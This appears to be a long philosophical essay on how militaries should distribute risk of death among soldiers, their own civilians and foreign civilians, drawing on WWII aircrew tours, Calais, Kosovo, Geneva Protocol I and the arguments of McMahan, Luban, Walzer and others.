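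In the Second World War, the British and American air forces used fixed tours of duty to limit how much danger one person had to face. They needed a limit because losses were heavy. Casualties in the US Eighth Air Force and the RAF's Bomber Command approached 60% of their aircrew, according to Wells (1992), in *Aviators and Air Combat*, and about 81,000 Allied airmen died. Davis (2006), in *Bombing the European Axis Powers*, notes that every other air force in the war kept its aircrew flying until they died or were physically unable to continue.

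The British Air Ministry wanted aircrew to have a 50% chance of surviving a tour. In January 1941 it recommended relieving Bomber Command crews after 30 sorties, though it expected them to fly a second tour after nine months as instructors. In 1943 it capped that second tour at 20 sorties. If a force loses a share r of its aircraft on each mission, a crew's chance of completing n missions is

chance of completing the tour = (1 − r)ⁿ

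A crew has a 50% chance of finishing 30 missions only if losses stay below about 2.3% per mission. But the head of Bomber Command, Arthur Harris, treated a sustained loss rate of 5% as acceptable, which gives a crew a 21% chance of finishing. In the raids on the Ruhr in June 1943 the rate was almost 6.5%, at which only about 13% would finish. These figures somewhat overstate the deaths, because some men whose aircraft went down survived as prisoners. Even so, crews were promised a definite break from combat after their tour but did not have the even chance that the Air Ministry had in mind.

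The American tours show how a soldier can be safer and still have good reason to complain. In December 1942 the Eighth Air Force announced that it would relieve crews after 30 sorties and 200 hours of flying, or at a commander's discretion after 25 sorties and 150 hours, whether or not replacements were available. In practice the limit became 25 sorties, and crews took it as a guarantee. In February 1944 Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, cancelled all such understandings. The Eighth raised the minimum to 30 missions and later to 35, and made relief depend on the needs of the command.

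The crews were angry, although falling losses made up for much of the increase in tour length. A crew has a 47% chance of completing 25 missions at a loss rate of 3% per mission, and a 49% chance of completing 35 at 2%, so a flier could have had slightly better odds under the longer tour. Davis thinks the air force's leaders had always meant to send veterans back into combat, and nobody seems to have set out to lie. But the announcement was worded so clearly that the crews had good reason to feel misled.

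### Whose deaths matter less

A commander may send a company because it is nearest to the ridge or best at mountain fighting, or he may send it because he cares less about losing it. The soldiers face the same 40% risk either way, but in the second case they can also complain that he values their lives less. That complaint would stand even if the risk were small.

The defence of Calais in May 1940 is a fairly clear case of troops chosen for a dangerous task because of where they were. About 4,000 British soldiers under Brigadier Claude Nicholson held the port alongside French troops while the main British army fell back on Dunkirk. Nicholson's superiors in London first told him that they had agreed in principle to evacuate his men. They later told him that there would be no evacuation, and that every hour he held out would help the rest of the army. About 300 of the British soldiers died,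 and some 3,500 became prisoners.

The garrison bore a heavy burden, but it is difficult to argue that the government placed little value on its soldiers' lives. One of the battalions came from the old regiment of Anthony Eden, the war minister, who took part in the decision. Churchill later wrote that he felt physically sick at the table that evening. The garrison also knew what the government was asking of it. Its strongest complaint would be that the stand was unnecessary. Churchill believed that it won time for the evacuation at Dunkirk, while Heinz Guderian, whose corps took the town, denied that it had delayed his advance. Even if Guderian was right, what the government owed the garrison depended on what the government could reasonably believe at the time.

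France's use of West African troops in the First World War is much more contested. France forced many of them to serve, and about 30,000 died. Marc Michel, a French historian, concluded in *L'Appel à l'Afrique* (1982) that they died at roughly the same rate as French infantry over the whole war. The American historian Joe Lunn objected in 1999 that this comparison does not account for how the army used them. Most West African battalions reached the Western Front only in the second half of the war, and they usually spent the winter in the south of France. Lunn argued that they died at a considerably higher rate than French infantry over the same period.

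The choice of period can easily make this much difference. If two regiments each lose 20% of their soldiers, one over 24 months at the front and the other over 12, the monthly risk is twice as high in the second. Monthly risk at the front seems the better measure of whether commanders risked some soldiers' lives more readily than others', which favours Lunn's approach.

The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, told senators in February 1918 that he would rather have ten black soldiers killed than one Frenchman, though he added that he respected them. By that ratio, a plan that killed 300 West Africans would be better than one that killed 31 Frenchmen. The remark does not prove that generals planned their attacks this way, but it would give any West African soldier good reason to doubt that his death counted as much as a Frenchman's.

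Casualty figures alone cannot show whether commanders shared danger fairly, because a unit may suffer heavy losses for being good at assaults. A commander's sincere belief that he chose a unit for its skill cannot show this either. French officers such as Charles Mangin thought that West Africans were natural assault troops, partly because they believed West Africans felt less pain. Henning's general point about lotteries is that a prejudiced person is unlikely to judge correctly that two people have equal claims and then favour one, because the prejudice will already have distorted the judgment. Drawing lots among "equally suitable" units therefore does not prevent unfairness if commanders' contempt determined which units they judged suitable.

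One test of fairness is whether the commander would have given the same order if a unit he valued more had been in the same place with the same training record. At Calais he almost certainly would have. It may be impossible to tell from a single attack by a single battalion, so the test has to look at many decisions together. If a commander keeps sending the same company to the ridge while others with similar records stay behind, its soldiers are entitled to an explanation, even if plan B had the fewest expected deaths every time.

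## Whether soldiers must take risks to spare civilians

Plan C has the fewest expected deaths of the three plans, but all the people it kills live in the town. A plan's *exchange rate* is the number of civilian deaths it adds, compared with another plan, for each soldier's death it avoids. Under plan C, 60 fewer soldiers and 30 more civilians are expected to die than under plan A, so the exchange rate is one-half. Compared with plan B, 40 fewer soldiers are expected to die, and the rate is three-quarters. A planner that minimises total deaths will accept any rate below one.

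The ex ante view also favours plan C, so a good reason to reject it would have to come from what soldiers owe civilians.

### Citizens in uniform

In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli military's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin, a general who had commanded the college, argued that military ethics requires too much of soldiers. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, quotes their claim that a combatant is "a citizen in uniform" whose life "is as precious as the life of anyone else". They argue that a state needs a compelling reason to endanger any citizen, and that its duty of protection is strongest towards people under its effective control. Kasher and Yadlin think a state is not responsible for enemy fighters operating among civilians in a place it does not control, so it should not make its soldiers take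 extra risks to spare those civilians.

This leads to a ranking, which Luban (2011) sets out in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*. An army should put the safety of civilians under its state's control first, then that of its own soldiers, then that of enemy civilians elsewhere. It may not aim at any of these civilians.

Israel invaded Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009. Ten Israeli soldiers and more than a thousand Palestinians died, and many Israelis believed that Kasher and Yadlin's articles had influenced the tactics. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that what matters is whether someone is a soldier or a civilian, whichever side they belong to. They argued that soldiers have the training and capacity to injure others, and should not shift the risks of war onto civilians, who lack that capacity. They added that a clear line between the two groups helps limit violence.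 In their view, soldiers under fire from a rooftop should therefore try to get close enough to see who is inside the building, or to aim at the fighters on the roof, rather than pull back and call in artillery that may destroy the building.

Margalit and Walzer defended this with four versions of one case. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizes an Israeli kibbutz, and the Israeli army has to retake it. The civilians inside are Israelis in the first version, foreign volunteers who support Israel in the second, and foreigners who came to protest against Israel in the third. In the fourth, the residents have escaped, and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Soldiers would surely take risks to spare the Israelis, and none of the later changes seems a good reason to take fewer. Kasher and Yadlin answered that a kibbutz is under Israel's effective control whoever is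 in it. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army does not have to fight its way into a place it controls.

The four cases are a good argument against ranking civilians by nationality, but they do not show how much risk soldiers should take. Margalit and Walzer say only that soldiers need not take risks that are suicidal or that make the mission impossibly difficult.

McMahan agrees with their conclusion but not with most of their reasons. He argues that a criminal does not gain a right to hit back at people who defend themselves just because they can injure him. He also argues that if the aim were simply to limit violence, surrender would often be the surest way to do so, since most invaders use force only to get something else.

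The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* objects that the traditional view values soldiers' lives only as a means of winning. When the enemy lives among civilians whose support the army needs, commanders cannot shift risk to the civilians or to the mission, so soldiers bear nearly all of it. This is a fair complaint about commanders who never consider how a precaution endangers their own troops. But someone can think soldiers should bear more danger without thinking their lives matter less, just as people send firefighters into burning buildings without valuing their lives less.

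### McMahan's argument

McMahan's target is the *priority of combatants*, the view that soldiers may impose risks on civilians to avoid a greater risk to themselves, or on some versions even a smaller one. He considers only soldiers with a just cause and only deaths that nobody intends. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A state's duty to protect its soldiers cannot permit them to harm outsiders in ways that would otherwise be wrong.
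2. Soldiers, including most conscripts, have a duty of their role to take risks.
3. Soldiers who choose a safer tactic that harms more civilians kill people. Under the more dangerous tactic, they let some of their own side die.
4. Killing an innocent person is harder to justify than letting one die.
5. So soldiers should usually accept greater danger if this spares civilians.

He supports the first step with an example. A mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. The son could not justify injuring a bystander by saying that it helped his mother do her duty. An orphan on the same errand would be permitted to do exactly as much as the son.

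Kasher and Yadlin might instead mean that a state cannot demand so great a sacrifice from a citizen for the sake of a foreigner. McMahan replies that if a sacrifice is too great for a state to force on its own citizens, it is also too great to force on innocent people elsewhere. If the state could win only by forcing such a sacrifice on one group or the other, it would have to accept defeat.

For the second step, McMahan imagines a gang beating someone up. A police officer can stop them in two ways. One is safe for him but injures the victim, though less badly than the gang would. The other spares the victim but gives the officer a smaller injury. It seems that the officer should accept the injury, while a passer-by with no duty to step in could take the safe option.

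Volunteers accept a soldier's duties when they enlist. Conscripts do not, but McMahan argues that if a country needs an army and conscription is the fairest way to raise one, the people it calls up may have a duty to serve, which would include a duty to take risks. Someone conscripted unjustly into a just war that they had no duty to join is an exception. McMahan thinks such cases are rare, because when a just war needs more soldiers, most people who are able to fight ought to volunteer. This argument is more convincing for a country under invasion than for a war to rescue foreigners, which people may have no duty to join. McMahan is unsure about people who enlist only because they are poor.

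The third and fourth steps explain why soldiers cannot simply put themselves first. Most people think someone may save their own life rather than the lives of two strangers, but far fewer think someone may save their own life by doing something that also kills a bystander. The Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri objected that no elected leader would endanger soldiers to defend enemy civilians as he would to defend his own civilians. That may be true, but McMahan points out that it is irrelevant, since the civilians here need protection from the soldiers' own weapons.

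The distinction between killing people and failing to rescue them is less clear for a commander than for a soldier. Under plan A the enemy kills the soldiers, but the commander ordered them into the line, which is more than failing to rescue them. The soldiers' duty to take risks has to justify that order, so the argument depends on the second step as well as the fourth.

Soldiers defending their own country have another reason to spare its civilians, who include their friends and relatives and are less able to fight. McMahan also allows some exceptions. Soldiers may shift part of the danger to civilians whom the action makes safer. They may also put their own safety first when losing them would endanger a just cause and so lead to more wrongful killing in the end. The second exception would equally allow them to endanger civilians of their own country, so it does not support ranking civilians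 by nationality.

### How much risk is enough

Luban tries to say more about the amount of risk. He compares two ways of fighting in a city. Soldiers can go from house to house and hold their fire when civilians are present, or they can destroy buildings from a distance. His *risk transfer ratio* measures what happens if they choose to fight from a distance:

risk transfer ratio = added risk to civilians ÷ risk that soldiers avoid

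Luban applies it to one of Walzer's examples. Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this gave any Germans a chance to shoot him. Luban supposes that Richards had a 50% chance of being killed or injured if he warned Germans, and that civilians were certain to be killed or injured if he gave no warning. If only one occupied cellar in ten held Germans, the warning gave Richards a 5% risk. Luban puts the ratio of the civilians' risk to Richards's at 20 to 1. Strictly it should be 18 to 1, because one time in ten there would be no civilians to harm, but Richards had a strong reason to shout a warning at either ratio.

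Luban argues that soldiers must never choose a tactic with a ratio above one, because that would treat their lives as worth more than civilians' lives. He thinks their duty probably goes further, partly because soldiers create the danger. Similarly, if a company's blasting goes wrong, its workers should not run away and leave bystanders to face the consequences. Accepting risk for others is also part of a soldier's professional honour, as it is for firefighters. Luban therefore concludes that soldiers must accept ratios below one, "perhaps significantly less than one", but he gives no figure and thinks people with combat experience are better placed to judge.

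The size of the soldier's risk matters too. Luban thinks a 5% risk may be reasonable to ask of Richards, but giving a warning would have been heroic if each one had carried a 50% risk. A very low ratio can also be a sign that an army is being too careful. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a US patrol in Afghanistan that came under fire and asked for smoke shells to hide its withdrawal. The gunners aimed a kilometre away for fear of hurting civilians, and the smoke was useless. Smoke shells seldom injure anyone, so the patrol was left in serious danger to spare civilians a remote risk.

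Soldiers may take heroic risks for their own people without owing the same to everyone, but Luban holds that the minimum risk they must accept is the same for all civilians. An army exists to protect its own country's people from the enemy, while it owes everyone the duty not to kill innocent people with its own weapons. Similarly, drivers owe pedestrians abroad as much care as pedestrians at home.

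Commanders sometimes say that soldiers deserve extra protection because they are military assets. Luban calls this double counting, since it counts both a soldier's life and his usefulness, but only the life of a civilian. A surgeon in the town might also save others later. McMahan's exception seems to allow a narrower version of the claim, but commanders would have to show that these particular losses threatened the outcome of the war. With the three plans, they could not point to the present battle, because every plan is equally likely to hold the line.

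### The bombing of Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces to stop their attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The deaths of eighteen US soldiers in Somalia earlier in the decade had damaged the Clinton administration, which now gave almost absolute priority to avoiding American casualties. NATO sent no ground troops, and its pilots flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft guns to reach them, which made targets harder to identify and hit. NATO had no combat deaths. Luban estimates that its air strikes killed more than a thousand civilians, though that figure may be too high. The dead included Albanians whom NATO had come to protect.

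Nobody knows how many more airmen would have died, or how many civilians would have been spared, if the pilots had flown lower. The exchange rate depends on both numbers. If 20 more airmen would have died and 200 civilians would have been spared, NATO accepted ten civilian deaths for each airman it saved. If 200 more airmen would have died and 100 civilians would have been spared, the rate was one half, the same as in choosing plan C over plan A.

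On Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, NATO could put its pilots first, because its members did not control Kosovo. McMahan thinks NATO was wrong to bomb the way it did. NATO could ask the Albanians to share the dangers of the intervention, since they stood to gain from it, but it tried to keep its own forces out of danger altogether. He contrasts the pilots with private citizens who happen to be in Kosovo and can save many Albanians only by sacrificing some of their own lives or by accidentally killing an equal number of Albanians. These citizens could choose the second way because, unlike the pilots, they had no duty to intervene.

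Luban doubts that Clinton would have intervened in Kosovo if it had meant sending ground troops. A government in his position might argue that its public's fear of casualties makes protecting its soldiers a military necessity. Luban objects that this argument would allow an army to kill more foreign civilians the more timid its country was. McMahan concedes that if intervening states had to bear all the danger themselves, they would intervene less often, which would be bad for people in need of rescue, so the law should let states share some of the danger with civilians. NATO's bombing from high altitude may well have been better than doing nothing, but that does not excuse NATO if it could have flown lower.

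### What the law requires

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 160 member states. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage". Article 57 requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive, and must warn civilians when circumstances permit. Luban notes that these rules apply regardless of the civilians' nationality.

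Neither article specifies how much danger soldiers must accept, and "feasible" is vague. It can hardly cover every precaution that is technically possible, however many soldiers would die. But if it excluded any precaution that added any risk to soldiers, the rule would require almost nothing. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted feasibility to depend on everything relevant to military success, but the Red Cross commentary on the treaty rejects this as too broad.

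Plan A is feasible in the ordinary sense, since the force can carry it out and it is as likely to work as plan C. A strict reading of article 57 would therefore rule out plan C. The commander could reply that a precaution is not feasible if it leads to the deaths of sixty soldiers, and nothing in the treaty's wording shows that he is wrong.

Luban argues that, under article 51, a tactic whose only advantage over another is that it saves a certain number of soldiers may not kill a larger number of civilians. This is a sensible reading, but the article prohibits "excessive" harm without giving a number, so a government could dispute it. The statute of the International Criminal Court is looser, because it makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Luban warns against treating that as the standard of right conduct, since criminal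 laws leave a margin in favour of the accused.

McMahan finds the same gap in just war theory. Suppose one attack will kill two civilians and no soldiers, while another is equally likely to succeed but will kill four soldiers and no civilians. The first attack satisfies the traditional principle of discrimination because it does not aim at civilians, proportionality if its target is important enough to justify two deaths, and necessity because it kills fewer innocent people than the second. But people can still reasonably ask whether the soldiers should choose the second. The exchange rate is one half, as it is between plans C and A. McMahan thinks just war theory needs a new principle for such choices.

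Commanders can sometimes spare civilians without losing more soldiers. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that reforms in Afghanistan reduced the civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force by 69% by 2012. The rate at which its troops died in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006. Much else changed in those years, so the comparison does not prove that the precautions added no risk for troops. It still gives a staff good reason to look for a fourth plan before accepting plan C.

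### Rules that states have accepted

Benbaji and Statman's *War by Agreement* (2019) gives rules a larger part in deciding what soldiers owe. In their example, a driver will die unless she swerves, which will kill somebody else. On an ordinary road, she must stay in her lane. In the Sahara, where there are no lanes, they think she may swerve. The only difference is the convention of keeping to lanes, which determines whether she would wrong the other person by swerving.

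They think a social rule can change people's rights in this way if it meets three conditions. Everyone must be able to expect to benefit from it before knowing how things will turn out, it must not create or entrench unjust inequalities, and most people must actually follow it. They argue that the traditional rules of war meet these conditions. Under these rules, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers but may not aim at civilians, and civilians must stay out of the fighting. Soldiers may harm civilians as a side effect only if the harm is proportionate and they have tried to minimise it.

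Benbaji and Statman think that even reluctant conscripts accept these rules by becoming soldiers, just as a man who boxes only because he desperately needs the money cannot complain when his opponent hits him. They also quote McMahan's reply that taking a risk is different from giving up a right. Someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night accepts a risk of robbery but does not permit anyone to rob him.

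This approach can explain why soldiers bear dangers that civilians do not, but it does not set an exchange rate. States follow a rule that armies should try to spare civilians, but they disagree about how hard armies must try. One could ask instead what rate states would agree to in advance. A state that valued its soldiers and its civilians equally, and was as likely to fight near foreign towns as near its own, would lose the fewest people under a rate of one. But a powerful state that always fights abroad would want a higher rate, and a weak state that expects invasion would want a lower one. If states adopted the powerful state's preferred rate, the rule might well fail the fairness condition. If states have not agreed on a rate, Benbaji and Statman's theory gives the commander no clear answer about plan C.

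### What the public would accept

In August 2014, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how a large, representative sample of Americans would weigh soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes the experiment. Participants read an invented news story about a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. The United States could shell the village, which would kill 200 civilians and put no American troops at risk, or send soldiers from house to house, which would kill no civilians. The number of American deaths expected in the assault ranged from 5 to 50, depending on which version of the story participants read.

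| American deaths in the assault | Civilians killed per American saved by shelling | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | The assault, by 50.5% |
| 50 | 4 | Shelling, by nearly three-quarters |

The numbers affected participants' choices, but about half still preferred shelling when it would kill forty civilians for every American it saved. They did not see these ratios, and some may have cared more about destroying the laboratory than about trading civilian lives for American ones. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, Schubiger and Dill found that only the aim of minimising American military casualties overrode both moral and legal demands.

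In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) compared public attitudes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to prefer protecting their own soldiers to sparing foreign civilians. Israelis were also more nationalistic, and less likely to think that their soldiers had consented to risking their lives. Across individuals, both attitudes helped explain whom people wanted to protect. The public seems to care about consent much as philosophers do, although McMahan would say that a conscript can owe civilians this protection without having consented.

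These surveys show what pressure a democratic government may face, but they are poor evidence of what soldiers owe civilians, because the people the shelling would kill were not surveyed.

### An exchange rate for the town

| Position | Exchange rate | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin, if the state controls the town | Close to zero, because civilians come first | Reject |
| Kasher and Yadlin, if it does not | No fixed limit, though the harm must not be excessive | Accept |
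| Margalit and Walzer | No figure, but soldiers must take risks that are not suicidal or ruinous to the mission | Reject |
| McMahan | Below one, with no exact figure | Probably reject |
| Luban | At most one, and perhaps far less | Unclear |
| Benbaji and Statman | Whatever rate states fairly accept and follow | Unclear |

McMahan's verdict is only probable because he says people may harm bystanders in defending someone if the harm they prevent "significantly exceeds" the harm they cause. Preventing sixty deaths while causing thirty might meet that test if those in danger were ordinary people. The test is harder to meet when they are soldiers whose job is to take risks so that others do not have to.

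Luban's upper limit rules out less than it may seem to. Plan C would reach a rate of one only if each inhabitant's risk doubled to 1.2%, for 60 expected deaths, when the alternative is plan A, or rose to 0.8% when the alternative is plan B. If half of the American participants really were willing to accept forty civilian deaths per soldier, they would let 2,400 of the town's 5,000 people die to spare the 60 soldiers.

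The rate also depends on whether it compares deaths or each person's risk. Plan C's rate against plan A is a half when measured by deaths but a tenth when measured by individual risk. Luban compares individual risks in Richards's case but numbers of lives when he discusses the law. The number of lives is the better measure for plan C, because a limit based on individual risk would ignore the size of the town, as the ex ante view does.

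A rate of one half is low enough that reasonable people can disagree about plan C. The case against it is still fairly strong, because the commander's own guns would kill people who have no duty to accept the danger, and he has another plan that will work. He also cannot argue that people are allowed to favor their own lives because, as Luban points out, someone who gives orders from headquarters is not choosing whether to save himself.

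The army can also spare the town without requiring heroism of any soldier. Under plan A, each soldier would face a 6% risk, close to the 5% that Luban thinks an army might reasonably have asked of Richards. Under plan B, soldiers in the ridge company would face a 40% risk, which is much nearer to the level he calls heroic. The townspeople can demand that the commander reject plan C, but they have no claim about how the soldiers then divide the danger, because the town is equally safe under plans A and B.

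## Moving danger from one civilian population to another

Sometimes soldiers cannot take the danger on themselves, and a commander can choose only which civilians will face it. Suppose plans A and B are no longer possible, and the force has to hold the line with its long-range guns. If the line breaks, the enemy will kill about one in ten of the town's 5,000 inhabitants. If the guns fire from an eastern site, stray shells will give each inhabitant of the town a 0.6% risk of death, as in plan C. If they fire from a western site, stray shells will cross the border into a neutral country and land on a village of 2,500 people, giving each villager a 1% risk of death.

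The eastern site has 30 expected deaths and the western site has 25, so an AI planner that minimises deaths recommends the western one. The villagers could object that the battle has nothing to do with them.

### How the deaths come about

Most people care about how a plan causes deaths as well as how many it causes. Suppose a flood is about to drown 200 people in a town. Army engineers can save them, but ten people elsewhere will die as a result.

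In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka describes the common view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The engineers may have only enough sandbags for one place. If they protect the town and ten people drown in a hamlet, they have allowed those deaths. But if they drive lorries over a crowded footbridge because it is the only way to reach the town in time, and the bridge collapses and kills ten people, they have caused the deaths.

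People can cause harm by redirecting an existing threat or by creating a new one. The engineers would redirect a threat if they opened a sluice that turned the water away from the town and into the hamlet, where it drowned ten people. They would create a new one if they blew up a hillside to dam the river and the rocks killed ten people below. *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (McMahan 2016) points out that many people find redirection easier to justify. It is hard to say why, and in both cases ten people who were safe are killed.

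The last distinction is between harming people as a side effect and using them as a means. Suppose a militia has seized a dam upstream and is causing the flood. If the army shells the militia's barracks and ten villagers next door die, their deaths are a side effect. If it shells the village to frighten the militia into giving up the dam, their deaths are a means. One test is to imagine that the villagers had already left. Shelling the barracks would still save the town, but shelling the empty village would no longer frighten the militia into giving up the dam.

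A person can use someone as a means without causing their death, as in Hurka's example of letting a person die in order to inherit their money. Hurka thinks just war theory gives most weight to whether soldiers intend the harm. Many of the theory's supporters would forbid a government to kill 10,000 foreign civilians intentionally, even if this were the only way to save 100,000 of its own from terrorists. He thinks the difference between causing and allowing harm carries less weight but still matters. A government may save its own citizens from a natural disaster rather than a larger number of foreigners, but it may not kill that many foreigners to save its citizens from an attack.

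None of this distinguishes the town from the village, because at either site the guns would create a new threat and cause deaths as a side effect. If the villagers have a stronger objection, it must rest on something else.

### The hundred hostages

McMahan thinks it matters who gains from a military action. An *expected beneficiary* is a civilian whose overall risk of harm is lowered by the action, even if it adds new risks. Someone who becomes much richer because of a war, but slightly more likely to die, is not an expected beneficiary. A *bystander* is a civilian who is put at risk by the action and gains no safety from it. The guns reduce the townspeople's risk from 10% to 0.6%, so the townspeople are expected beneficiaries, while the villagers are bystanders.

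In his main example, a government facing a humanitarian intervention imprisons 100 innocent civilians and announces that it will kill 50 of them, chosen at random. The intervening soldiers can prevent this in two ways. One will kill five of the imprisoned civilians as a side effect, and the other will kill five neutral civilians.

| Option | Each hostage's chance of survival | Hostages killed | Bystanders killed |
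|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Rescue that endangers the hostages | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| Rescue that endangers bystanders | 100% | 0 | 5 |

McMahan thinks the soldiers should choose the rescue that endangers the hostages. Every hostage has good reason to accept a 5% risk to escape a 50% one, while the bystanders would die only to make other people safer.

He supports this with a simpler case. A villain is about to make a victim lose a limb. A defender can stop him, but only by breaking either the victim's arm or a bystander's. It seems clear that the defender should break the victim's arm, since the victim will still be better off than if nobody had stepped in. If the villain cannot pay compensation, the defender owes the victim nothing, but a bystander with a broken arm would have a claim against the defender, or perhaps against the victim.

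McMahan's argument adds something that a comparison of each person's ex ante risk leaves out. Both favour endangering the hostages if the soldiers know which five bystanders will die, because each of those five has 100 percentage points at stake and each hostage only five. But if the five would come at random from a neutral village of 100 people, each villager would face the same 5% risk as each hostage. The comparison of risks would then be a tie, while McMahan's argument would still favour endangering the hostages.

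### Beneficiaries who end up as victims

Some hostages will be worse off because of the rescue. If it kills five at random, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them would have survived if the soldiers had done nothing. It may seem odd to tell that hostage's family that the rescue was for the hostage's benefit.

McMahan replies that soldiers have to justify a strategy when they adopt it. At that point, everyone it puts at risk has reason to want it. The people at risk also know that carrying it out will require particular acts that are bad for some of them, and that no strategy could work if soldiers had to stop whenever an act was bad for someone. Those who turn out to be unlucky therefore have no right to expect the soldiers to abandon it.

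This conflicts with Frick's stage-by-stage test, which requires each act to be justifiable to everyone at the time. McMahan's reply is convincing when the soldiers cannot tell whom they will hit and cannot stop halfway without losing all the hostages. It is weaker if they learn during the rescue that a particular hostage is behind the door they are about to blow open, and there is another door they could use. Her earlier reason to want the rescue would be a poor justification for killing her when they could easily avoid it.

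### When bystanders may bear the cost

Another objection is that people who need rescuing have often suffered a great deal already, so it might be fairer to spread some of the harm to people who have so far been lucky. McMahan sees some truth in this, but he thinks soldiers may shift harm to bystanders only if this greatly reduces the total expected harm to innocent people. For example, a man whom a villain has already beaten up may not break a bystander's arm instead of his own on the grounds that he has suffered enough.

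This condition counts against the western gun site, which would reduce expected deaths only from 30 to 25. If the neutral village had 500 inhabitants instead of 2,500, moving the guns would reduce expected deaths from 30 to five, and the commander could probably justify it. McMahan does not say how large the reduction has to be. A planner that only minimises deaths would move the guns in both cases, and would do so even if it saved only one life.

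The view implies that if soldiers defending their own country must kill either a few of their fellow citizens or an equal number of neutral civilians, they should kill their fellow citizens, because those citizens gain from the defence. McMahan accepts this, though he expects many people to reject it.

McMahan also considers a choice in Kosovo between accidentally killing Albanians, whom NATO was protecting, and killing an equal number of Serbian civilians. Many people would rather spare the Albanians, and he suggests that this is because they regard many Serbian civilians as partly responsible for the persecution. He tests this explanation by replacing the Serbs with Greeks or Bulgarians, which removes any suspicion of guilt and leaves who gains from the intervention as the only difference between the groups. It then seems wrong to make the Greeks or Bulgarians die to protect an equal number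 of Albanians.

### How many lives a plan must save

*Wide proportionality* compares the harm an action does to innocent people with the good it achieves, above all the harm it prevents. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who have made themselves liable to it, such as a murderer whose intended victim fights back. McMahan thinks defenders may do more harm to such attackers than they prevent, but may harm innocent people only if they prevent substantially more harm than they cause. He thinks an equal benefit may be enough when the same people suffer the harm and receive the benefit.

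What counts as "substantially more" depends on assumptions that philosophers dispute. Suppose people may kill up to two bystanders as a side effect of saving their own lives, and can pass this permission on to the soldiers who defend them. If soldiers may also do a little more to save a fellow citizen, they may kill three foreign civilians as a side effect of saving one of their own civilians. McMahan, however, thinks that nobody may kill even one bystander to save their own life, and that sharing a nationality makes hardly any difference.

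To find a stricter figure, McMahan turns to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think this is permissible. McMahan guesses that philosophers use five because fewer people would agree if the number were four or three. Diverting the trolley only redirects a threat, while attacks in war usually create new ones. He concludes that many people's intuitions commit them to requiring that at least six lives be saved for each bystander killed.

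The permissive and strict standards therefore differ by a factor of eighteen. The strict figure is also less secure than it looks, because it rests partly on an example for which philosophers may have chosen the number five only because nobody would dispute it. It is still a useful reference point, since anyone who accepts a lower ratio in war has to explain why war is different.

Even an exact ratio would not determine who should bear the danger. In the hostage example, the rescue that endangers bystanders saves 50 people in expectation and kills five. That ratio of ten to one easily meets the strict standard, and the rescue is no more deadly than the other one. But McMahan thinks this rescue would be unjust, because the soldiers could have put the risk on the people they were saving.

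It also matters who was in danger at the start. Suppose soldiers can save 100 civilians with an attack that will kill 20 bystanders, and five to one is the lowest acceptable ratio of people saved to people killed. Ten of the soldiers will die unless they defend themselves in a way that kills two more bystanders. Only the 100 civilians needed saving at the start, so killing 22 people to save them falls below the acceptable ratio. McMahan says it is a mistake to count the ten soldiers as saved too, which would make the ratio 110 to 22 and keep it at five to one. A planner that counted every soldier it protected as a life saved could make a mission look proportionate by first sending more soldiers into danger.

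### Why civil standards are a poor guide

*Standards of Risk in War and Civil Life* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) argues that soldiers need a stronger justification for endangering foreign civilians than governments need for the risks they impose or allow in civil life. Governments build dams and power stations that will probably kill a few people, for example, and they allow driving, which certainly kills people.

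People who live near a power station usually use its electricity, and in a democracy they have some say over whether the government builds it. Drivers endanger one another, so none of them has a strong complaint about a similar risk from the others. Bazargan-Forward thinks each of these facts makes a resulting death count for somewhat less when we weigh a policy's benefits against its harms. Foreign civilians near a military target usually gain nothing from the attack, have not agreed to it and pose no comparable risk to the soldiers, so he thinks their deaths should count in full. He allows that some humanitarian interventions are exceptions.

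He compares two policies. The first will probably kill 100 people over ten years, all of whom agreed to the risk and could expect to gain from it. The second will probably kill 75, but it moves the risk to people who did not agree to it and have nothing to gain. He thinks the second policy is arguably worse. For that to be true, each death under the first policy must count for less than three-quarters as much as each death under the second.

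The claim that some deaths count for less sounds harsh, but Bazargan-Forward explains it by arguing that the second policy wrongs its victims and the first does not. He also thinks expected benefit makes some difference even without consent. If someone had to stop either one person from smoking or another from exercising, against their wishes, it would be better to stop the smoker, because the interference would at least do the smoker some good.

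He does not say how large the discounts should be, which limits what the argument can settle. It could easily justify keeping the guns at the eastern site when the choice is between 30 deaths in the town and 25 in the neutral village. If the village would have only five expected deaths, justifying the same decision would require counting each death in the town for less than a sixth as much as a death in the village, which seems far too little.

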